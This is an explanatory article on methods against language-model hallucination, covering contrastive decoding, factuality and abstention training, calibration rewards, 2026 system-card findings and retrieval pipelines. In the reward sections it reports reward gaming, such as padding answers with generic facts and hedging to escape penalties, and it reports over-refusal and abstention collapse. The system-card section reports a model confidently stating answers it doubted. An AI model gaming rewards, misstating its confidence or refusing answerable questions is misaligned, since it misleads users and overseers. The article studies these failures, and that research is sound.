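*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compares token probabilities from two layers of the same model, so it needs no source. A model normally computes these probabilities only from its last layer. DoLa also computes them from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability grows between the two. The idea is that later layers contribute more factual knowledge, while earlier ones suggest what is grammatical or common. If "20" had a probability of 0.5 at the earlier layer and "12" had 0.2, and both had 0.4 at the last layer, DoLa would choose "12" because its probability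 had doubled.

DoLa can only bring out what the model has learned, so it can't supply a missing fact. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that only outside knowledge helped much with confabulations. DoLa can also work against a source that contradicts the model's memory. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) reports a test with Llama 2 in which DoLa raised accuracy on ordinary questions with passages from 32.5% to 33.5%, but lowered it on NQ-Swap from 26.3% to 21.4%. CAD raised accuracy on NQ-Swap to 31.9%.

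Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search*, tried to reduce repetition and invention at once. Their method, FECS, takes the four most probable tokens and gives each a score with three parts:

(1 − α − β) × probability − α × similarity to the text so far + β × similarity to the source

The program measures similarity between the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the model's last layer, and uses the closest match in each text. Chen and colleagues set both α and β to 0.3. For the clinic, "12" would gain from its match in the source. (If the model had already written "12", the repetition penalty would cancel part of that gain.)

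An older method, Contrastive Search, has the repetition penalty but no reward for similarity to the source. One of its summaries shows how penalising repetition can cause an error. The article said that a young footballer had been on trial with West Ham. The model had already used the club's name, and it then wrote "Upton Park", the club's ground at the time, which the article didn't mention. Varying a name is good style, but here it added a claim about where the trial took place. With FECS, the model wrote "West Ham" again.

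With a 6.7-billion-parameter model, FECS raised an automatic faithfulness score on news summaries from 40.8 under Contrastive Search to 52.0, while reducing diversity by about 1%. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model writing dialogue, it reduced diversity by 35%. FECS was also slower than greedy decoding, taking 8.2 seconds per summary instead of 2.4.

### Letting memory help with the wording

CAD treats the model's memory as a source of error. Yang and colleagues regard it as a source of natural phrasing too, and their method, Collaborative Decoding (CoDe), adds the two streams of probabilities instead of subtracting one:

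α × logit with the source + (1 − α) × logit without it

This α is a weight on the source, between 0 and 1. Ordinary decoding uses a weight of 1, and CAD at strength 1 uses the same formula with a weight of 2. The clinic example shows what happens as the weight changes.

| Weight on the source | "12" | "20" | "a dozen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (CAD at strength 1) | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 (ordinary decoding) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
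| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 (equal mix) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Mixing the streams equally makes "20" the most likely choice. A weight of 0.8 makes "12" the most likely again and still raises "a dozen" from 0.10 to 0.14, but it also raises "20". No fixed weight is right for every token, because memory helps the model choose between "opened" and "started out" but can give it the wrong number of beds.

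CoDe therefore calculates a new weight at each step:

α = δ × C(source) ÷ (C(memory) + δ × C(source))

C is the model's confidence, calculated with or without the source. It equals the square root of the model's highest probability divided by its entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. The factor δ is 3 × e^d, where d is the divergence between the two streams. The source gets more weight when the streams diverge or when the model's confidence is higher with the source than without it.

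In the clinic example, the two rows contain the same three probabilities in a different order, so the model's confidence is the same in both. The divergence is about 0.22 bits, which makes δ about 3.7 and the weight about 0.79, and "12" gets the highest score. If the streams had agreed completely, the weight would have been 0.75.

The formula treats confidence as evidence of knowledge, which is risky. Suppose the model were 99% sure of "20" without the source, with the rest split equally between the other two tokens. This confidence would reduce the weight on the source to about 0.5, and "20" would be the most likely token, with a probability of 0.88.

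CoDe has a second step to prevent this. It takes the four leading tokens and gives each one a reward for similarity to the source, much as FECS does, and another for how strongly the model's attention links the token to the source. The final score is 0.4 × the mixed probability + 0.3 × the sum of the two rewards. For "12" to overtake a "20" that far ahead, the sum of its rewards would have to be higher by slightly more than 1. Each reward can be at most 1, so this could happen but is not assured.

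CoDe then picks the highest-scoring option, with no random sampling. In the original clinic example it writes "12", as greedy decoding would, and the higher probability of "a dozen" does not change the output. The added variety comes from places where several phrasings are nearly tied and memory determines which one scores highest.

### The comparison on FaithDial

Yang and colleagues used Llama2-7B-chat to compare CoDe with ten other rules on FaithDial, a collection of conversations in which each reply should draw on a supplied piece of knowledge. These are the results for the rules discussed here.

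| Rule | Diversity | Creative use of the source | Replies judged faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 31.4 | 30.0 | 86.9 |
| Beam search | 30.8 | 25.6 | 89.3 |
| Nucleus | 35.6 | 34.3 | 79.7 |
| Factual-nucleus | 34.1 | 32.9 | 82.0 |
| DoLa | 32.8 | 32.3 | 87.3 |
| FECS | 32.8 | 28.0 | 88.1 |
| CAD | 29.2 | 21.7 | 90.4 |
| CoDe | 35.6 | 29.9 | 90.8 |

Diversity measures how rarely word sequences repeat. The creativity score is higher when a reply uses much of the source without copying long runs of it.

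The methods in the table other than CoDe show a fairly clear trade-off between diversity and faithfulness. Nucleus sampling has the most diversity and the fewest faithful replies, while CAD has the opposite. CoDe matches the diversity of nucleus sampling and slightly exceeds the faithfulness of CAD. This is consistent with the theoretical limit on combining naturalness with accuracy, because that limit constrains only the best possible systems.

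CoDe does less well on creativity, scoring far above CAD but well below nucleus sampling and no better than greedy decoding. Without the second step, creativity rises from 29.9 to 33.9, but the share of faithful replies falls from 90.8% to 85.5%, which is lower than greedy decoding's. Mixing in memory makes the replies less like the source, and the second step pulls them back towards it, so CoDe eases the trade-off between creativity and faithfulness but does not remove it.

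The faithfulness judge was a language model that Yang and colleagues had to train themselves because the developers of the original hadn't released it. With such a judge, the 0.4-point difference between CoDe and CAD is too small to mean much. Five people also compared replies to 200 of the prompts. They preferred CoDe to every other method they were shown for faithfulness, and chose its replies as more natural 1.5 times as often as those from greedy decoding. These human results make it less likely that CoDe only does better on automatic measures.

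Llama 2 was released in 2023, and the choice of rule mattered less for newer models. The table below uses top-k sampling, which draws each token from a fixed number of the most probable ones (50 in this test).

| Replies judged faithful (%) | Greedy | Top-k | CAD | CoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 86.9 | 75.3 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 | 91.5 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.9 | 91.6 | 91.9 | 92.6 |

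Random sampling lowered Llama 2's score by almost 12 points but Qwen2.5-14B's by only 0.3. A likely reason is that the newer model gives the supported token such a high probability that random sampling usually picks it. CoDe's advantage over greedy decoding also shrank, from 3.9 points to 0.7. Yang and colleagues gave every model the right piece of knowledge, selected by people, whereas a deployed system may have to work from whatever its search engine retrieves.

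### When the source agrees with memory

Tests from 2026 show that CAD can damage answers that were already right. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) used the same six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and four versions of Qwen3. The questions came with passages that either agreed with or contradicted what a model had probably memorised. Scores are out of 100.

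| Method | Passage contradicts memory | Passage agrees with memory | Tokens processed, relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.0 |
| Instruction to answer only from the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| Two Views | 67.4 | 75.5 | 3.1 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

CAD scored 7.8 points higher than plain sampling on passages that contradicted the model's memory and 2.1 points lower on the others. If these scores carry over to real use, CAD does better overall only when more than about a fifth of the passages contradict the model's memory. Doubling CAD's strength increased the 2.1-point loss to 7.7 points.

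The formula explains the loss. Suppose the clinic source gives the same probabilities as before (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), but the model already favours the right answer without the source, giving "12" a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. The source has made "12" less likely and "20" more likely, perhaps because "2019" is a distraction. CAD amplifies that change, so at strength 1 it gives "20" a probability of 0.75, although ordinary decoding would have chosen "12" with or without the source. A similar error occurred when Llama-3.1-8B was asked to name the actor from a passage listing "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Plain sampling gave the right answer, but CAD gave the character's name.

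*Two Views, Two Strengths* reduces the damage by handling the passage and the instruction to use it separately, whereas CAD removes both at once. It compares the normal prompt with two others, one that contains an unrelated passage and one that tells the model to ignore the passage. It applies the second comparison more strongly because that comparison has little effect when the passage agrees with the model's memory. On questions with ordinary passages, this method made 3.7% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 7.1% for CAD, but it has to run three streams instead of one.

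*Accept or Repair* describes a simpler approach that did better. The program first generates an answer in the usual way and keeps it if the same words appear in the passage. Otherwise, it tries up to two replacements, the first generated with CAD, and normally rejects any that repeat what the model would say without the passage. On ordinary passages, it made only four of 24,639 initially correct answers wrong.

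The check compares words rather than meaning. If someone asked how many beds the clinic opened with, it would accept "12" and reject "20", but it would also reject "a dozen", which is correct, and accept "2019", which is wrong. The check works for short answers, which often appear word for word in the passage, and the method also improved results for one-sentence answers. A summary that combines several paragraphs would need a better check.

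Another proposal, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026), avoids CAD's losses by rarely intervening. It decodes without the source when both streams largely agree and the model is confident without it. Otherwise, it decodes normally if the model is confident with the source, and applies a CAD-style adjustment to the remaining 1% to 2% of tokens. In the paper's tests, it scored up to 42 points higher than CAD on specially selected questions, many of which the models could already answer without a source. In the *Accept or Repair* tests, it did not harm ordinary answers but gained only 0.3 points on contradictory passages. It seems to prevent CAD's losses without improving much on plain sampling.

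Published comparisons can also depend heavily on how researchers set up the rival methods. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, raise the logit of every token that appears in the source, which in the clinic example would favour "12" but also "2019". On one set of news summaries, Llama3-8B scored 66.3 for factual consistency with this method and 45.8 with CAD. On NQ-Swap, however, Mistral-7B reached only 36% accuracy with the simplest version of the method, compared with 50% with CAD. COIECD, another CAD variant, scored only 3% in the same table, yet in *Accept or Repair* it averaged 62.2 on NQ-Swap over six models, almost level with CAD. The model versions and scoring differ between the two papers, but those differences are probably too small to explain the gap.

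None of these experiments used a model close in size to the largest current ones, and the six-model tests switched off Qwen3's ability to reason before answering. Most of the answers were a few words long. The experiments therefore give little evidence of how CAD or its successors would affect a long report written by a model that checks its own work as it goes.

### Who can use these methods

Users of a model through a company's website or API can usually change only the simplest settings, such as temperature, and sometimes not even those. Greedy decoding isn't always advisable, since Qwen3's documentation recommends against it.

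Factual-nucleus sampling requires control over the threshold at every token but not access to the network's internal activity. CAD and *Two Views, Two Strengths* need the model's scores for all possible next tokens under several prompts. Tao and Agrawal couldn't run CAD or their own method on GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI didn't expose those scores. Accept-or-Repair can check an answer from its text alone, but its repairs need the same scores that CAD uses.

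The remaining methods need access to the model's internals. DoLa uses intermediate layers, FECS uses the last layer's representations of tokens, and CoDe uses those representations as well as attention weights and two sets of scores. Outsiders can therefore use these methods only with open models, although a company could build any of them into its own products.

Slower generation may also discourage adoption, because CAD processes each new token twice. This adds little work when a long passage leads to a three-word answer, since the second prompt omits the passage, which is why CAD's token count above rose by only 18%. For a long answer to a short prompt, the work nearly doubles. *SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026) avoids the second pass by training a small draft model to follow the source and using it to speed up a larger one. The paper reports that generation became more faithful and 2.48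 times faster, but the draft model has to be trained, and the main attraction of changing the decoding rule is that it requires no training.

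## Training models to keep to the evidence and admit doubt

Training changes the probabilities a model computes, while a decoding rule only works with them. Training can make "opposite the railway station" an unlikely ending for the clinic summary, or make "I don't know" likely when the model lacks an answer. But it reinforces any behavior that scores well, and there are often easier ways to score well than being accurate.

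### Cleaning the reference texts

Summarisers learn to add unsupported details when they are trained on reference summaries that contain them, so a developer can check each claim in a reference summary against its source before training. If a reference summary about a clinic ends "opposite the railway station" but the source doesn't mention this, the developer can delete the phrase or drop both the source and its summary from the training data.

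Dropping pairs is simpler but skews the remaining data. A long reference is more likely than a short one to contain an unsupported claim, so filtering removes a larger share of the long ones. The model then trains on shorter summaries and will tend to write shorter ones. An automatic checker can add another bias. If it often rejects loose paraphrases, most of the remaining references will be close copies of their sources, and the model will learn to copy.

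### True answers that the model doesn't know

Many of the question-and-answer pairs that developers use to train chatbots have no source to check against. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that even true answers can encourage hallucination if the model didn't already know them.

They worked with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short questions about places, people and organisations. To test which questions the model could already answer, they asked each one with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. If all 170 answers were wrong, they labelled the question unknown. One unknown question was "Where is Benedict located?" The correct answer is Hubbard County, but the model's answers included Louisiana and Texas. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size with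 different shares of unknown questions.

The copies' accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when they had learned most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the copies had learned all the answers, and their accuracy on new questions had fallen. For a copy trained only on unknown examples, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. Even on questions the original model reliably answered correctly, that copy's accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%.

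A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × known share learned − 8.3 × unknown share learned

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, the formula gives about 41% once the model has learned only the known half, and about 36% once it has learned the whole set.

Developers can therefore stop training early or filter out the unknown examples, and neither remedy reduced accuracy in these tests. Stricter filtering did reduce it, as training only on questions that the model always got right gave 40.5% at best, compared with 43.6% for questions it got right some of the time. Gekhman and colleagues used lower accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination because the model had no option to abstain.

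*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two later findings that help explain why learning new facts leads models to hallucinate. After a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the name in the answer, even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that has learned that one place is in Hubbard County might say that other places are there too. And when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, its reply resembles those paired with unfamiliar questions in training.

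That resemblance suggests changing those replies to "I don't know", as a method called R-Tuning does. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that samples 256 answers to each training question and relabels the question "I don't know" if all of them are wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory, ordinary fine-tuning produced 75.2% wrong answers and 24.8% right ones, while the relabelled data produced 33.5% wrong and 19.9% right. But the model had not learned very well when to say "I don't know". On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, which were outside its training, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right before training.

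### Preferring the more accurate answer

Preference training needs only a way to decide which of two answers is better, not a reference answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used VeriScore, an automatic checker that searches Google for evidence about each claim.

The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each of about 4,000 questions. For each question they picked the two answers that differed most in their share of supported claims, and trained the model to prefer the one with the higher share. Removing false statements shortens an answer, so the preferred answers would usually be shorter, and the model could learn to be brief instead of accurate. To prevent this, the researchers used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%.

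The restriction seems to have worked. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, and the number of supported claims per answer also rose slightly. But when GPT-4o compared the new answers with the original model's, it rated the new ones better only 37.8% of the time. The training had rewarded true statements, which can still be irrelevant to the question.

### Rewarding facts directly

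In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and a program scores each one. Training on mathematics and programming in this way doesn't seem to make a model more careful with facts. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with similar models that lacked this training, and found that the share of supported claims was 10 percentage points lower for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 points lower for QwQ-32B.

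A model can easily game a reward for factual accuracy. If the reward measures only the share of statements that are correct, the model can score 100% with a single safe statement. If the reward also counts facts, the model could recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Something close to this happened in the team's early experiments, when a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" answered that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

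Their reward has three parts to discourage this:

reward = supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1) + λ × log(1 + supported claims) + μ × J

J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise, while λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. The extra 1 in the first term prevents division by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers. On that term, an answer with a single claim that is true scores 0.5, while one with 30 true claims out of 40 scores 0.73.

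The table gives averages over six sets of questions. All the trained versions started with fine-tuning on the most accurate of ten answers.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Preference pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reward for accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
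| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with detail weighted heavily | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version rewarded for accuracy and detail had the best factual scores but wrote the least helpful answers, which it padded with general facts. The main model was rewarded for accuracy and relevance, with no separate reward for detail.

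That model still made about 11 unsupported claims per answer, down from 22. Nobody checked the results by hand, because doing so costs an estimated $4 per answer. Training used a faster version of VeriScore and a small judge model, while the final evaluation used the original VeriScore and GPT-4o. Changing the checkers makes it less likely that the model only learned the quirks of one of them, although the two versions of VeriScore may share many quirks.

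Other researchers guard against the same shortcuts differently. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a reward for readability and a penalty for length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward that tracks faithfulness more closely. The method splits the model's reasoning into sentences, calculates the share that the evidence supports, and adds that share to the reward for a correct answer. A model could presumably collect much of this reward by copying sentences from the evidence.

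Factual rewards can also improve recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports substantial gains on new questions, even though the models answered without reasoning first. The method needs questions that the model sometimes gets right, because a model that always fails never earns a reward to learn from. It therefore helps the model recall facts it has only weakly learned, but it can't supply a birthday the model has never seen.

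### A price for wrong answers

None of these factual rewards gives specific credit for declining to answer. A scoring rule can do that with a threshold, t, for how sure the model should be before it answers. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t ÷ (1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t, so answering raises the expected score only when p is above the threshold. Suppose the model has no source and is 60% confident that the clinic has 12 beds.

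| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

At t = 0.75, the calculation is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Plain accuracy would reward the same guess.

Awarding t points for abstaining and none for an error creates the same incentives. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The right threshold depends on the harm an error would do. As they point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift.

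They therefore propose stating the rule in the question, as many human exams do. With a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 per question when it didn't know the rule and 0.18 when it did, while Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22. Stating the rule also changed the case for having a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. That check had lowered plain accuracy, but it raised the scores of all four models tested at every stated penalty. (For the no-penalty condition, where abstaining made no sense, the check picked the better of the two answers.)

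Ordinary users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so developers still have to choose a default.

### Training with the penalty

Wei and colleagues used the rule with t = 0.5 as a training reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Their method, TruthRL, samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

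Suppose a group contains one "I don't know" and one wrong answer. An ordinary reward gives both −1, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the pair. TruthRL's reward gives the "I don't know" 0 and the wrong answer −1, which reinforces the abstention. If the group instead contains three right answers and one "I don't know", the average is 0.75 and training discourages the abstention. The same reward can therefore encourage or discourage abstention, depending on whether the model can answer the question.

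The researchers trained on one set of questions and tested on four. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages of all questions. The abstention figures are what is left after subtracting the right and wrong answers from 100%.

| Training | With documents: right | Wrong | Abstained | From memory: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
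| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

When the model was given documents, TruthRL produced 7.8 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the right-or-wrong reward, and 28.9 fewer wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. TruthRL also generalised better than R-Tuning. On GSM8K, TruthRL abstained on only 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right.

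Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of 0.5 and -0.5 for abstaining. They concluded that a neutral 0 was best, but their main score subtracts one point per error, which favours the reward built around the same penalty. Here are their results on the test set that belongs with the training questions, along with a second score that subtracts three points per error.

| Reward for abstaining | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score, error costs 1 | Score, error costs 3 |
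|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

If an error loses three points, only the model that was rewarded for abstaining scores higher than one that never answers. No single reward suits every use. *TIAR* (2026) mentions a method that lets the user choose t and sets the reward for abstaining at 2t − 1, which is 0.5 when t is 0.75.

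### When the penalty silences the model

A scoring rule that is right for a rational test-taker can still go badly wrong in training, as *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows. A model has a general tendency to answer rather than abstain, which affects its behavior on many questions. If the training questions are hard enough that answering loses points on average, each update weakens this tendency, on easy questions as well as hard ones. Eventually the model almost never answers, so there are almost no correct answers for training to reward.

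Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but this doesn't help much, because the pull weakens along with the reward signal. For a model that answers with probability a, both are proportional to a × (1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress.

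Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering 500 new, easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, though it was still right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer them. This drop did not occur when they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions. A seven-billion-parameter version also stopped answering, then partly recovered after about 6,000 updates.

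They found another fault in group-based training like TruthRL's, which divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. In a group with one wrong answer and three abstentions, the wrong answer counts as −1.73 after the division, whether the penalty was 1, 3 or 9. So when the model seldom answers, the size of the penalty makes no difference, and the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

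TruthRL's penalty was 1 from the start, so this fault didn't affect it. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions were also easy enough to avoid a collapse, perhaps because of the documents. That is plausible but untested. Their own experiments used a mixture designed to meet the conditions for collapse, and the model chose between answering and refusing with a single token. Nobody yet knows whether refusals in free-form text behave the same way.

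Their remedy is to have the model answer every question during training and report how confident it is. The system applies the threshold only after training, withholding answers whose confidence falls below it. In the small model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The deployer can also change the threshold without retraining, so the same model could serve a quiz app and a pharmacy with a different threshold for each.

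### Putting doubt into words

Che and colleagues read a model's confidence from its internal activity. A chatbot's users see only words, such as "probably" or "I'm 90% sure", which the model generates the same way as the rest of its text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often it is right. Its wording can therefore express more or less confidence than the consistency of its answers justifies, as when it writes "certainly" before an answer that changes every time someone asks.

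Token probabilities are also an imperfect guide to a model's confidence. If a model gives "12" a probability of 0.5 and "a dozen" 0.4, the total probability for that number is 0.9, but neither token's probability shows this. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that asking a chatbot for its confidence can work better than reading its token probabilities.

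To test calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If 100 answers are each given with 90% confidence and 60 are correct, the gap is 0.30. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

A reward for correct answers alone does nothing to close these gaps. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, a confident error and a hesitant one earn the same. Developers can add the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). *RL-ARC* (2026) uses this reward:

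reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.40 if it reports 100% confidence, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.24 if it reports 60%. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the reported confidence matches the chance of being right, but a small mismatch raises it only slightly.

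The correctness term also matters, because the Brier penalty alone can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model with a 40% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average by answering honestly, but nothing by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Adding a point for a correct answer raises the honest answer's average score to 0.16, while the deliberately wrong answer still scores 0. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier penalty, because at equal weights the incentive to be right almost vanishes on very hard questions.

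Calibration training can work very well on familiar kinds of question. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy went from 34.5% to 35.8%. A low calibration error can be hollow, because a model that attached "36%" to every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone. The Brier score rules that out here. The constant "36%" would score about 0.23, and the trained model scored 0.166, so its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones. (Before training it scored 0.504, far worse than the constant.)

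The model in that study made nearly as many errors as before, and almost all of the improvement came from changing what it said about them. A well-calibrated model can still make avoidable errors if its uncertainty never affects what it writes, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* also notes.

Calibration can fail in other ways:

- It tends to get worse when the questions differ from those in training.
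- Stated confidence may track the wrong thing. Che and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which it followed a model's commitment to its answer more closely than the answer's correctness.
- Vague hedging can fool a grader. If "possibly 12 beds" earns credit when the number is right and escapes the penalty when it is wrong, the model will learn to hedge everything.

A hedge can also be unfaithful. The clinic source gives the number of beds as 12, so a summary with "probably 12" adds doubt that isn't in the source. A model writing a summary should express doubt only where the source does, or where the source is hard to interpret.

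### Does abstaining only trade errors for unhelpfulness?

A common objection is that training a model this way only makes it decline to answer more often, without improving its answers. *KARL* (2026) argues that earlier methods, including TruthRL, reduce hallucination but make models refuse too often and lose accuracy.

The TruthRL figures for answers from memory largely support this objection. On average, wrong answers fell by 32.6 percentage points, abstentions rose by 33.7, and right answers fell by 1.1. The loss of right answers was larger in some cases. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B's right answers from memory fell from 7.9% to 3.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%. The objection is weaker when the model is given documents, because Llama then gave 6.7 more right answers per 100 questions than before training.

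Replacing false answers with "I don't know" can be worthwhile even if the model gets no more answers right. A reader who sees "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but has no reason to if given a false birthday. Kalai and colleagues also argue that no amount of knowledge would remove the need to abstain, because some questions have no available answer. The case for abstaining is weaker when the stakes are low or the user has nowhere else to look. For example, a person trying to remember the name of a song would probably rather have a guess.

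Refusing questions that the model could have answered is harder to defend. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a way to limit such refusals in models that search for information. The developer estimates the model's chance of answering each training question correctly, then sets the base reward for refusing at 1 minus that chance, so refusing a question that the model gets right 90% of the time earns only 0.1. During training, the program lowers the reward if the model refuses too often and raises it if the model refuses too seldom.

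### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. These results suggest that the balance between errors and abstention still shifts from one release to the next.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how the model answered 100 hard questions without searching the web. It got 60.1% right, admitted doubt on 12.9%, and got 27.0% wrong, so it was about twice as likely to give a wrong answer as to admit doubt. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than its predecessor, but named "wet blanket" responses as an exception to the general improvement.

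More troublingly, Anthropic reports in the July card for Claude Opus 5 that it found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Abstention training can't have taught the model everything it needed, because it had doubts that didn't appear in its answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without documents. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, by an amount within the margin of error. However, it was less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

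A model that recalls more facts isn't necessarily better at avoiding wrong answers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for recalling facts but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the correct one.

OpenAI reported a large improvement for GPT-6 Astra, whose hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, according to The Next Web (2026). A model could achieve that by giving more correct answers or by declining to answer more often, and readers can't tell which without the abstention rate.

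## Supplying sources and checking drafts

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" makes fewer errors, but the user still doesn't get an answer. Developers can instead give the model documents that contain one. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt before the model writes. Developers can also have software check the draft before anyone reads it.

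### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a health authority's website has two pages about the clinic. The 2019 page announces that it has opened with 12 beds under Dr Osei. A 2024 page reports that "inpatient capacity at Station Road has risen to 20". A user asks how many beds Dr Osei's clinic has. A typical system answers in five steps, and each can go wrong:

1. The system turns the question into a search query, such as "Dr Osei clinic beds". This query doesn't specify that the user wants the current number.
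2. It fetches passages that resemble the query. Simple systems match words, while others represent the query and each passage as lists of numbers and look for the closest match. The 2024 page mentions neither Dr Osei nor beds, so the search may miss it.
3. It selects a few passages for the prompt. The 2019 page is the best match for the query, although it is out of date.
4. The model writes an answer from the selected passages. Even if it receives the 2024 page, it could misread "risen to 20" as "risen by 20" and answer 32.
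5. The system attaches citations. It might give the right number, 20, with a link to the 2019 page, which doesn't support it.

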